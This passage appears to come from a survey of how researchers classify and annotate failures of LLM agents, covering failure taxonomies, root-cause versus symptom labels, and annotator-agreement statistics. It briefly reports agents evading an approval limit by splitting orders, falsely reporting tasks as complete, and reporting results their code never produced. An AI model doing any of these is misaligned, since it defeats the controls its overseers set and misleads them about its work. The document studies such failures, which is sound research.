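Interactions also led the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, to write a separate list of failure modes for multi-agent systems. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) consider agents that a single organisation configures and deploys. They argue that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". The table summarises their six failure modes and hypothetical examples.

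| Failure mode | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Other agents accept one agent's error and build on it | A forecasting agent reads 10,500 units as 105,000, and others order materials and trucks |
| Inter-agent communication failures | Agents misinterpret or lose information | One agent calls a fragile substation "stable", and another announces that power is back |
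| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models share the same weaknesses | Five agents miss the same new type of fraud |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors | A panel adopts the first agent's marketing plan without challenging it |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what others know, want or will do | One agent orders extra stock while another raises the price and drives away buyers |
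| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents pursue their own targets at the expense of the whole | An agent splits large orders to avoid an approval limit that another has set |

Reid and colleagues define a failure mode as a mechanism, and a risk as that mechanism together with its probability and severity. They leave the deploying organisation to assess severity, so their list cannot fill a complete row of a failure mode and effects analysis. They judge that exposure rises as systems become more complex and less centralised, but this judgement is a guide for planning, not a measured rate.

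The last example in the table resembles one of Reason's violations, since the agent seems to evade a rule on purpose. But Reid and colleagues use words such as "planning" for output that people would call planning if a person had produced it, without implying that the underlying process is the same. In this sense, "mixed motives" describes a pattern of behaviour and the conflicting targets behind it, which a developer can find in the agents' instructions.

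Monoculture collapse and conformity bias have no direct equivalents among MAST's fourteen modes. Both can end with every agent agreeing on a wrong answer, but they call for different fixes. Using different base models might help with a shared weakness, while hiding the agents' answers from one another might help with conformity. To distinguish the two, an annotator can look at what the agents answered before they communicated. The debates that Pitre and colleagues studied include these initial answers, because each agent first answered alone.

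## Whether to label the symptom or the root cause

An annotator who labels the symptom would put both monoculture collapse and conformity bias under "agreement on a wrong answer", and could do so from the last few messages. Labelling the cause would separate the two, but only if the trace includes the agents' earlier answers.

A second reader can find symptoms in the trace, and a program can often count them. Labeling them also doesn't require a theory of what caused them. For a similar reason, Chillarege and colleagues distrusted labels that record where a defect entered the product. The argument for labeling causes is that developers repair causes. A developer can't tell from a report of 40 failed tool calls whether to rewrite a prompt, renew a password or report a problem to a supplier.

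### One failed call with three possible causes

Suppose the invoice agent tries to convert 300 dollars to euros but ends the step without a usable amount. The table applies Li and colleagues' three explanations for a failed tool call to this step and adds their source labels.

| What a fuller log shows | Source | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent "US dollars" where the tool accepts only "USD" | Agentic (tool misuse) | Give the agent a clearer description of the tool |
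| The agent's call was valid, but the exchange-rate service was down | Non-agentic (external tool failure) | Add a second service |
| The service returned a garbled figure, and the agent did not check it | Mixed | Repair the service's output and add a check |

Li and colleagues would even record the same stage of work and agent capability for the first two cases, which would differ only in source and failure type.

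### The source-aware taxonomy

Li and colleagues call their taxonomy "source-aware" because it labels each episode with a source as well as a failure type, stage and capability. Of the 65 failure types, 34 are agentic, 22 non-agentic and nine mixed. The five stages are, in order, conditions inherited from the model's training, interpreting the goal, planning, execution, and writing the final response. The six capabilities are perception, learning, reasoning, actuation (carrying out actions), self-regulation, and interaction with people or other agents.

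Stages and capabilities together form a grid of 30 cells, which are locations and not failure types. An agent can reason badly while it interprets the goal, while it plans or while it writes up the result, and each of these has its own cell. Written boundary rules settle the common doubts:

- **Stage:** A bad choice of tool in a plan belongs to planning, while malformed arguments for the right tool belong to execution. If the agent misread the goal at the start, the label is goal interpretation, however late the wrong output appeared.
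- **Capability:** Choosing the wrong algorithm is a reasoning failure, and a malformed command is an actuation failure. Losing context counts as learning, and repeating a failed attempt counts as self-regulation.
- **Source:** Avoidable behaviour by the agent is agentic, and conditions outside its direct control are non-agentic. "Mixed" is for cases where both contributed materially or where the evidence does not settle the matter.
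- **Detail:** Annotators use the most specific type that the evidence supports. If it supports only a source, they use a general code for that source.

Of the 1,196 GitHub episodes, annotators coded 618 (51.7%) as agentic, 568 (47.5%) as non-agentic and ten (0.8%) as mixed. Nearly half of these reported failures therefore had a main cause outside the agent's behaviour. A scheme that only describes what the agent did could not classify them well.

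The split depends on what counts as avoidable. When an exchange-rate service goes down, one annotator might label the failure an outage, while another might label it the agent's failure to try a second service. The mixed category could have covered such cases, but annotators hardly used it. It also includes both episodes with two known causes and episodes whose cause nobody could establish.

The source label adds information that the grid lacks. One cell, actuation during execution, holds 771 of the 1,189 GitHub episodes with complete labels. Within that cell, 61% of episodes are labeled non-agentic and 39% agentic, so a developer who knew only the cell would often look for the fault in the wrong place.

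Li and colleagues also checked whether the source label matches where programmers made the repair. They inspected 50 episodes and found a visible fix for 17. Programmers had fixed all ten non-agentic failures outside the agent and four of the seven agentic ones in the agent. The other three fixes changed the configuration, the framework or the documentation. These results are encouraging, but the check is partly circular. An episode's record includes any available fix, so annotators may have inferred the source from the repair, much as IBM's programmers chose a defect type while making a correction.

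The types themselves seem to cover later work well. After freezing the taxonomy, Li and colleagues applied it to 69 failure records from 12 studies that appeared between July 2025 and September 2026. All but one, a case of "context collapse", fitted an existing type. But a good fit is easier to achieve with 65 types and a general code for each source than with a short list.

### Definitions of the critical step

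A source label identifies the part of the system at fault. Researchers mark a critical step to show when a run went wrong, but their definitions of that step pick out different steps in the same trace.

*AgentRx* provides 170 failed runs from 11 settings, including customer service, cloud incidents and web research. Annotators first marked every step at which an agent failed to make progress towards a correct outcome, and recorded why. They then chose the critical step, which is the first failure that contributed to the bad outcome and that the agent never put right. This second pass involved real choices, because annotators had marked 295 failures in the 44 runs of the multi-agent system Magentic-One, nearly seven per run. The annotation took 62.5 hours in total.

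Each critical step receives one of nine categories.

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Instruction or plan adherence | The agent departs from the required plan or policy |
| Invention of new information | It relies on something that no input supports |
| Invalid invocation | It sends a tool call with missing or malformed inputs |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | It draws a wrong conclusion from a result |
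| Intent-plan misalignment | It misunderstands the goal and plans for the wrong one |
| Underspecified user intent | It lacks information that it needs to finish |
| Intent not supported | No available tool can do what the user asks |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or a website's access rules block it |
| System failure | A tool or service cannot be reached |

The last two categories describe events visible in a log, while "intent-plan misalignment" requires a judgement about what the agent understood. A checklist of yes-or-no questions limits that judgement. For example, an error counts as an invalid invocation only if the tool reported that the call was malformed and the network was not the main problem.

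Who&When, a 2025 collection of failed multi-agent runs, instead defines the decisive step counterfactually, as the earliest step at which correcting a single action would have made the run succeed. Song and colleagues labelled a third candidate in their study of tool design, the first failed subtask that went uncorrected.

The following version of the invoice run, invented for illustration, shows how far these definitions can diverge:

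1. The agent plans to look up the caterer's invoices, add them and email the total.
2. It queries an invoice database that lists every amount in euros, but it misspells the caterer's name and gets no results.
3. It searches the company's files instead and finds the three invoices.
4. It reads the amounts: 400 euros, 250 euros and 300 US dollars.
5. It writes a new plan to add the three amounts, with no mention of conversion.
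6. It adds them with the calculator and gets 950.
7. It emails the total as 950 euros.
8. The accounts system replies that the figure doesn't match its records, and the agent ends the run with a message that the task is complete.

| What the annotator marks | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest step whose correction would bring success (Who&When) | 2 | With the right spelling, every amount would have been in euros |
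| Earliest unrecovered failure (*AgentRx*) | 5 | The agent found the invoices another way but never repaired its new plan |
| First failed subtask (Song and colleagues) | 6 | The addition is the first tool call to go wrong and stay wrong |
| First visible sign of the wrong total | 8 | Nothing before the reply shows that the figure is wrong |

Each step also suggests a different repair. A developer could make the database tolerate misspellings, tell the agent to check currencies when it plans, make the calculator reject mixed currencies, or stop the agent from ending a run after such a reply.

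Real annotations differ in the same way. *AgentRx* includes a run from Who&When in which a web-browsing agent could not open some documents at step 3, and the Who&When label places the failure at that step. The coordinating agent later passed the job to a file agent. At step 33, the file agent tried to read a file at a path that didn't exist, although it had saved the download elsewhere, and the run never recovered. *AgentRx* therefore marks step 33 and argues that the earlier label overlooks the recovery from the step 3 failure.

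That criticism is fair if the aim is to find the point where recovery stopped. It doesn't show that step 3 is wrong under the counterfactual definition, because if the browsing agent had opened the documents, the system would not have needed the file agent. *AgentRx* also calls its critical step "unrecoverable", but, as with Zhao and colleagues' lock-in, the trace shows only that the agent did not recover.

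### Testing a correction

The counterfactual definition is attractive because it states what a root cause should do: remove it and the failure disappears. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, give it in a form that amounts to this:

t* = the smallest t for which R(τ, t) succeeds

Here τ is the failed run, and R(τ, t) is the run that would follow if an ideal action replaced the one at step t. The responsible agent is the one that acted at step t*.

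A trace doesn't show R(τ, t), because the corrected run never took place. A researcher could go back to step t, substitute a better action and let the agents continue. Xia and colleagues point out that the results can be unstable, since changing one step also changes later prompts, tool results and exchanges between agents. The model's randomness adds to the instability. If seven of ten reruns succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Even ten reruns per step add up to 500 for a 50-step run. Some actions, such as sending an email to a customer, can't be repeated outside a simulation.

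In practice, people and models predict how the corrected run would have gone. The judge model in *Who Broke the System?* reasons about which correction would have worked but never executes one.

Taking the word "ideal" literally can also place the decisive step too early. In the invoice run, a better plan at step 1 that told the agent to convert foreign currencies would also have saved the task, so the formula selects step 1 even though it contained no mistake. The more foresight the ideal action can reflect, the more runs will have their decisive step at the beginning, where the label is least informative. Annotators can avoid this by considering only steps that were wrong given what the agent knew at the time, but they then have to agree on which steps those are.

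Several corrections may also be sufficient by themselves. Fixing step 2, step 5 or step 6 alone would have produced the right total. The definition selects the earliest, which makes the label unique, but that step may not be the easiest to repair or the one whose repair would prevent the most failures in other runs. The opposite problem arises when a run contains two independent errors. If the agent had also missed a fourth invoice after step 2, correcting the currency alone would still leave a wrong total, and there might be no single step whose correction is enough.

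*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts several valid attributions for one failure, so step 3 and step 33 could both be correct for the run with the unopened documents. *AgentRx* counts predictions up to five steps away as correct in some of its results, but that would not reconcile two labels 30 steps apart. However, accepting several answers requires annotators to find all the defensible ones, and it can raise a method's score simply because more answers count as correct.

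### How well models find the step

Reading long traces is slow, so researchers have tried using models to do the search. Xia and colleagues reran several methods from 2025 on one part of Who&When, including the method published with it, which they ran with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Given the whole trace at once, the model identified the responsible agent in 52.4% of runs and the exact step in 11.9%. Given one step at a time, it identified the step more often (19.0%) but the agent less often (28.6%).

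Their own method, AgentLocate, starts with a judge model that proposes an agent and a step. Three evaluators, the same model with different prompts, examine the proposal and cast votes weighted by their stated confidence. The researchers then fine-tune the judge on these discussions. With GPT-4o, this raised step accuracy to between 31% and 33%. All the percentages are multiples of 1/42, so the test set probably had 42 runs, in which case each run changes a result by 2.4 points. These figures describe older models, and models available in late 2026 may do better.

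*AgentRx* used GPT-5 and gave it more evidence. Before judging, the model writes checks based on the tool descriptions, any written policy and the trace so far. For instance, if an agent tells a customer that 11 kinds of T-shirt are available, one check counts the kinds listed in the tool's response. The judge then reads the trace and a log of failed checks. The table gives the share of runs in which the judge chose the annotated step or category.

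| Runs | Median steps | Step, GPT-5 alone | Step, with *AgentRx* | Category, with *AgentRx* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ-bench) | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 47.0% |
| Cloud incidents (Flash) | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 65.9% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% | 46.2% |
| Runs from MAST and Who&When | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 59.3% |

The figures for cloud incidents are high largely because the runs are short, since a random guess among three steps would be right a third of the time. On the longer runs, the judge missed the annotated step more often than it found it. The 75% average improvement over prior work that *AgentRx* reports is relative to an adapted version of the Who&When method. Compared with GPT-5 without the extra evidence, the average relative gain in the table is about 19%, and that figure uses the best of several variants for each set of runs.

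Underspecified user intent was the most common category in customer service, accounting for a third of the runs, but the judge never identified it correctly in the two configurations for which *AgentRx* gives results by category. A judge with an overall accuracy of 47% can therefore miss every case of one cause, and a developer who relied on these labels would not learn that agents were going ahead without information they should have asked for.

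A judge can also label a visible symptom instead of the cause. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent planned as if a PDF had been downloaded when it had not, so the annotators chose "invention of new information". Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked the system. The block stood out in the log of failed checks, and the judge chose "guardrails triggered".

Xia and colleagues found a related pattern across methods, which often wrongly blamed agents that verify results or retrieve information. They attribute this to earlier mistakes first becoming visible in those agents' work. Part of the explanation may be that judges, when unsure, guess an agent of a kind that is often at fault. Agents that verify or retrieve are among the most frequent true sources of failure, so such guesses would produce much the same errors.

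### Cause and symptom as separate labels

Annotators can record both the symptom and the root cause. *CUA-RECOVERY* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate desktop applications. It defines the root-cause step as the earliest action that the agent took while the task was still solvable and did not undo. It separately marks the first step at which the error becomes explicit in the trace.

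To find the root cause, one study built long tasks with a known correct value at every stage, such as the number of trophies to order. A program compared each failed run with these values, and human annotators checked the result. This avoids much of the guesswork of imagining how a corrected run would have gone, but it only works if someone has worked out the intermediate answers in advance.

The study covers 619 failures by six agents, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In 602 of them, the error became explicit during the run, a median of 17 steps after the root cause. In 361 cases, the evidence first appeared at the last step. For example, when a user asked for his usual salad order, the agent Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on. The error became explicit only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

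These delays are probably longer than in ordinary work because Hu and colleagues chained tasks together, using the output of one as the input of the next, which gives a mistake more opportunity to spread unnoticed. But Zhao and colleagues also found a gap of several steps between the decisive error and the first visible sign in terminal tasks they had not designed for this purpose. A label based on the first visible sign will often point to the wrong part of such a run.

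Hu and colleagues also tested whether noticing the problem was enough to fix it. They placed agents in the middle of their own failed runs, with the earlier history but no warning, and recorded whether the agents noticed a problem. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of the runs in which the agent noticed a problem succeeded, compared with 12.2% of the others. Agents often remarked on an error but then left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the error's consequences.

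GPT 5.5 recognised more errors when it took control 25 steps after the root cause than when it did so after 20 (21.0% against 16.2%), but it completed fewer tasks (18.9% against 25.5%). Hu and colleagues suggest that after 25 steps the symptoms were easier to see, but the screenshot showing the original mistake was no longer in the agent's context, which holds only the latest 20 screenshots. The two groups contain different sets of failures, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

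Even with separate labels, the line between cause and symptom isn't always clear. In this study, 23.5% of the root causes fall under "termination", which means that the agent stopped too early or ran out of allowed actions. Running out of actions describes how a run ended, but not necessarily why it failed. When another agent used up its actions by waiting 96 times for a command that had never reached the terminal, the annotators traced the failure further back, to a misreading of the screen.

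### Describing conduct without a cause

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, took a more modest approach and described what agents tend to do when they fail. He read 900 traces from three models (Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1) on ten tasks involving files, spreadsheets and databases. He used no predefined categories, noted patterns as they appeared and watched for their return. Four "archetypes" recurred:

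- **Premature action:** The agent guesses, for example, the name of a database column instead of looking it up.
- **Over-helpfulness:** It replaces something that is missing with a plausible alternative.
- **Context pollution:** Irrelevant material, such as an extra table, leads it to a wrong approach.
- **Fragile execution:** It sends malformed calls, gets stuck in repetition or recovers badly from errors.

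An annotator can apply most of these labels without deciding whether the model, the prompt or the task was at fault. "Over-helpfulness" does suggest a cause, and Roig connects it with the way developers tune models to be helpful. But an annotator doesn't need to accept that explanation to see that the agent used one company's data when the question named another.

A description of the symptom can be enough to suggest a fix. On a set of database questions, DeepSeek V3.1 sometimes found that a company was missing and used one with a similar name instead of giving the expected answer, zero. A second version of the task included instructions to inspect the database's structure first and to answer zero if the company was missing. The average success rate over eight rounds of 30 trials rose from 52.9% to 87.5%.

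The same result makes the cause harder to assign. If the original questions never specified what to report for a missing company, the failure could equally count as underspecified user intent, which is a fault in the task. The remaining failures support this reading, because most involved another kind of missing value, which the added instruction didn't mention. The label "over-helpfulness" directs attention to the model's training, which agent developers usually can't change, even though one extra sentence in the prompt fixed most of the problem.

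Other traces don't reveal a root cause. Llama 4 Maverick failed 28 of 30 attempts at a task with four spreadsheets, and in 14 of them it began to repeat itself incoherently while correcting its own code. Roig found no clear trigger in the logs. Any root-cause label for these runs would be a guess, but "generation loop" is accurate, and a developer can use it right away by having the scaffold detect the repetition and restart the step.

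## How consistently annotators apply the categories

If a root-cause label is partly a guess, two annotators can assign different labels to the same trace. Published agreement on agent failures ranges from nearly perfect to no better than chance. Part of that variation comes from the categories, but much of it comes from how each study chose its traces, trained its annotators and calculated agreement.

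### The agreement figures for MAST

MAST's agreement between annotators (κ = 0.88) is among the highest, but it is an average from the final rounds of annotation. In each round, three annotators labelled five traces, and Cemri and colleagues revised the definitions after a discussion. The discussions alone took about ten hours.

This score, like the one Xiong and colleagues reached for tool-call errors, doesn't measure how well new annotators would agree. These annotators probably settled many points during ten hours of discussion without writing them down. They also continued the rounds until agreement was high, so the final score may be partly due to chance.

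Each round used only five traces, so luck could have affected κ. An annotator checked each trace for fourteen modes, making 70 yes-or-no decisions per round. If chance agreement was about 0.74, as the tests of MAST's LLM annotator imply, a κ of 0.88 means that two annotators disagreed on only about two of the 70. One more disagreement would have lowered κ by about 0.05.

A harder test is to apply the finished definitions to systems that were not used to develop them. Cemri and colleagues report a κ of 0.79 for two such systems, OpenManus and Magentic-One, but their introduction describes this figure as a check on the LLM annotator, while their methods section describes it as a further round among human annotators. If the second description is right, this is better evidence for the categories than the 0.88, because nobody adjusted the definitions to fit these traces. However, the sample was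 probably tiny, because the released set of traces labeled by three experts contains only 21, which leaves about six for this round after the 15 used in development.

The LLM annotator, OpenAI's o1 model with worked examples in its prompt, matched the human labels in 94% of decisions, with a κ of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked, and the experts had marked 83% of the failures it reported. This annotator produced most of the labels in MAST-Data. If it missed every mode equally often, each mode's published share would hardly change. But Cemri and colleagues warn that an automated annotator may confuse modes with similar symptoms, which would move labels from one mode to another.

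### Why 94% agreement can mean a low κ

The gap between 94% and 0.77 comes from chance agreement on absent modes, and it widens as a label becomes rarer. Suppose two people check 100 traces for a failure, and each finds it in only five.

| | Annotator B: yes | Annotator B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: yes | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Annotator A: no | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Suppose two annotators each find a particular failure in 5 of 100 traces, and they agree on whether it is present in 94 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.905, so Cohen's κ ≈ (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37. If each had found the failure in half of the traces, the same 94% agreement would have given a κ of 0.88.

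Some researchers report other measures for this reason. Prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) fixes chance agreement on a yes-or-no label at one half, which reduces the formula to 2p_o − 1, or 0.88 in this example. AC1, proposed by the statistician Kilem Gwet, sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers. This makes chance agreement small for rare labels. Here π is 0.05, chance agreement is 0.095 and AC1 is about 0.93.

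The same 100 pairs of labels produce 0.37, 0.88 or 0.93, depending on the measure. The lowest figure is the most informative for someone who wants to find the traces with this failure, because the annotators flagged eight traces between them and agreed on only two. The other two figures are high mainly because the annotators agreed that the failure was absent from most traces. If annotator B had answered "no" 100 times without opening a trace, B would still have agreed with A on 95 traces, giving a PABAK of 0.90 but a κ of zero.

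κ has its own weakness with rare labels, which is that it depends on very few traces. If B had also flagged one of the three traces that only A flagged, κ would have risen from 0.37 to 0.52. A table of counts like the one above lets readers see both problems, and it takes up little space.

In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined what they call state drift, in which an agent acts on outdated information even though the current version is in its context. A DeepSeek model judged each failure twice, and on 179 failures from shopping tasks, its two passes agreed 91.6% of the time on whether the failure was drift. Because one answer dominated, the agreement coefficients differed widely, with κ at 0.17, PABAK at 0.83 and AC1 at 0.91.

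Fan and colleagues report 77.8% agreement and a κ of 0.67 for the same yes-or-no decision on 36 failures from a different benchmark. These figures are incompatible, because κ could be at most about 0.58 at that level of agreement.

### What a single figure can hide

Many studies calculate one κ across all the categories of a taxonomy. This pooled figure can look respectable even if annotators don't agree on any single category beyond chance.

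Pooling decisions across failure modes can produce a high κ even when annotators never read the traces. For example, two annotators might each say "yes" at random 90% of the time for a common mode and 10% of the time for a rare one. They will agree on about 82% of the decisions for each mode, which is the agreement expected by chance, so κ is zero for both. When the decisions are pooled, each annotator has said "yes" half of the time, so chance agreement falls to 50% and κ becomes (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. This value reflects only the annotators' knowledge of which mode is common.

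In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two people used 12 failure modes to label 200 runs in which leading models had failed at hard tasks. Their pooled κ was 0.66, but six of the modes fell below 0.5. The paper's chart of results combines those six under "others" so that readers don't rely on their separate counts.

Another way to expose weak categories is to calculate κ for each one and average the results. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, did this for two models that labelled 10,000 ordinary chatbot conversations, not agent runs. When the models judged whether each conversation had failed and whether the failure was visible, the pooled κ was 0.62, but the average across categories was 0.46.

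### An independent use of MAST's categories

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed breakdown in *Repair or Resample?*, which is also a rare test of some of MAST's categories by people outside the original team. They collected 536 failed runs of web tasks from three multi-agent frameworks. Three annotators with backgrounds in software engineering labelled every run independently, using four categories adapted from the most common MAST modes.

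Luan and colleagues had three annotators, so they used Fleiss' κ. It measures observed agreement as the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over all cases, and estimates chance agreement from how often the annotators as a group use each label. The interpretation is otherwise the same as for Cohen's κ.

| Category | MAST modes it draws on | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Task-constraint violation | Disobey task specification | 0.70 |
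| Repeated or stalled progress | Step repetition; unaware of termination conditions | 0.37 |
| Unresolved runtime condition | Fail to ask for clarification; task derailment | 0.72 |
| Plan-action-outcome inconsistency | Reasoning-action mismatch | 0.69 |

The category with the lowest agreement merges two modes that make up 28% of all labels in MAST-Data. Annotators had to decide when repetition becomes a failure. Under the codebook, it counts only once it is clear from the trace that the current plan cannot succeed. A single justified retry doesn't count, and neither does a retry with new parameters. Two annotators can see the same three searches and disagree about whether the second had already shown that the third was pointless.

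Rarity doesn't explain this low κ. The published agreement figures imply that the annotators marked repeated or stalled progress in about 21% of runs on average. A fourth annotator then reviewed each run along with the three sets of labels and made the final decision. The category appears in 54% of runs in the final labels, so its measured frequency depended on who applied the definition.

Luan and colleagues merged modes, extended one category to cover execution errors, and studied different tasks, so their results don't show that MAST's own annotators had the same trouble. The results still suggest that anyone who adopts the taxonomy should test this boundary before relying on the counts.

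### Results across studies

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that carry out a scientific project from the first idea to a written paper. Three experts labelled 50 runs with a taxonomy of 45 failure patterns, revising the taxonomy until their agreement reached a κ of 0.85 in the fifth round. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 synthetic agent runs, about half of them unsafe. It labels each unsafe run with the source of the risk, the failure mode and the resulting harm.

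| Study | Sample | Annotators | What they labelled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 15 traces in three rounds | 3 | 14 modes for each trace | κ of 0.88 in the final rounds |
| Fei and colleagues | 50 research runs | 3 | 45 patterns for each run | κ of 0.85 in the fifth round |
| Li and colleagues | 150 GitHub episodes and 80 literature records | 2 | Source, stage, capability and type of each failure | κ of 0.61 to 0.79, after 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot |
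| Shi and colleagues | 200 failed runs | 2 | 12 modes for each run | Pooled κ of 0.66; six modes below 0.5 |
| Luan and colleagues | 536 failed runs | 3 | Four categories for each run, and the step at fault | κ of 0.37 to 0.72 by category; all three chose the same step in 73.9% of runs |
| Li, Luo and colleagues | 50 unsafe runs | 3 | One failure mode, risk source and harm for each run | Match with the final labels: 60–72% for failure mode, 82–86% for risk source, 80–88% for harm |

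The two highest results come from the last rounds of a process in which annotators discussed their disagreements and changed the definitions. Fei and colleagues' description suggests that their experts returned to the same 50 runs in each round. If so, the experts could also have remembered what they had agreed about a particular run.

Li and colleagues tested agreement under conditions closer to how a codebook is ordinarily used. Their second annotator trained on separate material, then labelled the sample without seeing the earlier labels or any model output. Their κ of 0.65 for the failure type is lower than 0.88, but the test was harder, with 65 types to choose from. Differences between taxonomies in the last column mostly reflect differences in the test procedures.

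### Whether a run failed, how, and why

Annotators probably agree less as the question becomes more interpretive. They are likely to agree most on whether a run failed, less on how it failed, and least on why it failed.

Five reviewers audited all 1,000 runs in *ATBench* and changed the verdict of safe or unsafe for only 5. They changed 165 of the more detailed labels, affecting 129 of the 497 unsafe runs. The reviewers were correcting labels from an automated process, so these counts don't measure agreement between people, but they do indicate which labels are harder to get right.

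Fan and colleagues found a steeper drop. The judge's two passes mostly agreed on whether a failure was state drift. The judge also had to classify why the agent had used the outdated value, for example because the conversation mentioned it more often or because the agent never applied a later revision. For that classification, κ was 0.00, 0.01 and 0.09 on three sets of tasks. κ can be near zero even when the passes usually agree, if one explanation dominates the answers, so these values don't prove that the passes often disagreed. But the labels carry almost no reliable information about the mechanism, as Fan and colleagues also conclude.

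They responded by building a benchmark in which the mechanism is known beforehand. Each scenario is a series of statements and revisions, from which a program calculates both the right answer and the wrong answer that a particular faulty strategy would give, such as trusting the value mentioned most often. If an agent gives that wrong answer, nobody has to interpret the trace. The match is still indirect evidence of the strategy, because an agent could reach the same wrong answer another way.

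Other results don't fit the expected order. Of the three labels in *ATBench*, the risk source is closest to a cause, since it identifies the earliest factor that made the run unsafe. On average, the three annotators matched the final risk-source label in 84.7% of cases, the same rate as for the harm label. They matched the final failure-mode label, which describes what the agent did, in only 67.3%.

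Annotators using the source-aware taxonomy also agreed better on whether the agent or something outside it was responsible (κ of 0.71 for GitHub episodes and 0.79 for literature records) than on the specific type of failure (0.65 and 0.72). In Luan and colleagues' study, κ was 0.81 for the kind of step at which the failure arose, such as a tool call or a tool's result, but 0.62 for the main category of failure.

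Two features probably explain these exceptions. One is the number of options. The source-aware taxonomy has three values for responsibility and 65 for failure type. *ATBench* has 8 risk sources and 14 failure modes, and Li, Luo and colleagues note that the failure modes are closer to one another in meaning.

Agreement also depends on whether the trace contains the evidence. A risk source may be an instruction in a tool's output to skip verification, which any reader can point to. Fei and colleagues likewise found it easier to agree when a failure left concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the written report. They are less confident in labels that require judging whether the agent reflected adequately on its own work. This weakens their main conclusion, that current agents lack a "metacognitive loop" for checking and revising what they produce, because it relies partly on such judgements.

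A cause can therefore be easier to label than a symptom if it appears in the trace and annotators have only a few options to choose from. Fan and colleagues' study also used a short list of mechanisms, but the traces did not record why the model preferred one value to another.

### Models as annotators

Most of the published counts are based on labels assigned by models, so they are only as reliable as those labels. The next table compares model labels with human ones.

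| Study | Model or method | κ with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | o1 with worked examples | 0.77 |
| Shi and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 |
| Fei and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, one call with the transcript | 0.53 for 45 patterns; 0.62 for four groups of root causes |
| Fei and colleagues | An agent that can open the run's files and execute code | 0.75 for the patterns; 0.83 for the groups |
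| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.81 for failure types on GitHub; 0.72 in the literature |

Shi and colleagues used their judge to extend the labels from 200 runs to 6,028. The extra runs make the percentages more precise, so another sample would give similar results, but they can't correct the error if the judge consistently mislabels one of the failure modes.

The agent that Fei and colleagues used as a judge found 80.7% of the patterns that the experts had marked, compared with 63.5% for the single call. Fei and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge's access to the files. The agent being judged may report a result that its code never produced, and a judge with only the transcript can't detect this. The explanation is plausible, but the judge also had a detailed rubric, nine rules drawn from earlier mistakes, and an automatic check that sent weak analyses back to be redone.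 The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of file access.

Their figures may also be somewhat too high, because the test used the same 50 runs on which the experts had refined the taxonomy. A language model also helped decide whether a problem described by the judge matched one described by the experts.

*ATBench* reports much worse results. GPT-5.4 identified the right failure mode in 13.5% of unsafe runs, and the best model tested, a small one trained for this kind of diagnosis, reached 16.5%. A random choice among the 14 modes would be right about 7% of the time. People reached 67% on their sample of 50, so the ambiguity of the categories can account for only part of the models' errors. GPT-5.4 was 73.7% accurate at the simpler task of telling safe runs from unsafe ones, so a model that detects failures fairly well may still label them poorly.

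### Agreement without correctness

Annotators sometimes agree because they share information, habits or mistakes. In the source-aware study, the first human annotator agreed more closely with DeepSeek-V3.1 on the GitHub failure types (κ of 0.81) than with the second human annotator (0.65). Software, including a language model, had proposed candidate labels during the annotation, and the first annotator may have accepted some doubtful suggestions that the second never saw. The two figures come from samples of different sizes, so the gap doesn't prove this. Li and colleagues rightly treat the agreement with the model as secondary evidence and report it separately. The coding labels that Claude Opus 4.6 drafted for Zhao and colleagues raise the same problem.

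Two models may have even more in common than a person and a model do, since developers train them on much of the same text. Two passes of one model differ only by random variation. On Fan and colleagues' set of 36 failures, DeepSeek agreed with itself in 77.8% of cases and with GPT-4o in 69.4%. DeepSeek classified 63.9% of the failures as drift and GPT-4o 55.6%, but both classified the same failure as drift in only 44.4% of cases, which is the figure Fan and colleagues used. They also had two people label failures, and where these people differed from the judge, they found less drift. Even counting only the failures that both models classified as drift may therefore overstate it.

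Potts and Sudhof's experiment shows that limiting what annotators see can raise agreement. When two models annotated full conversations, they reached a κ of 0.62. In a second version, models first tagged each turn with signals from a fixed list, such as a user expressing frustration. The two annotators then received only a short report of the signals that three models had found, and κ rose to 0.84. When they received the conversation as well, κ fell to 0.77.

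The annotators agreed less when they had more evidence. The report presumably left out details that two readers could interpret differently, some of which may have been important. If all three models had overlooked a false statement, it would have been missing from the report, and both annotators could have agreed that the conversation went well.

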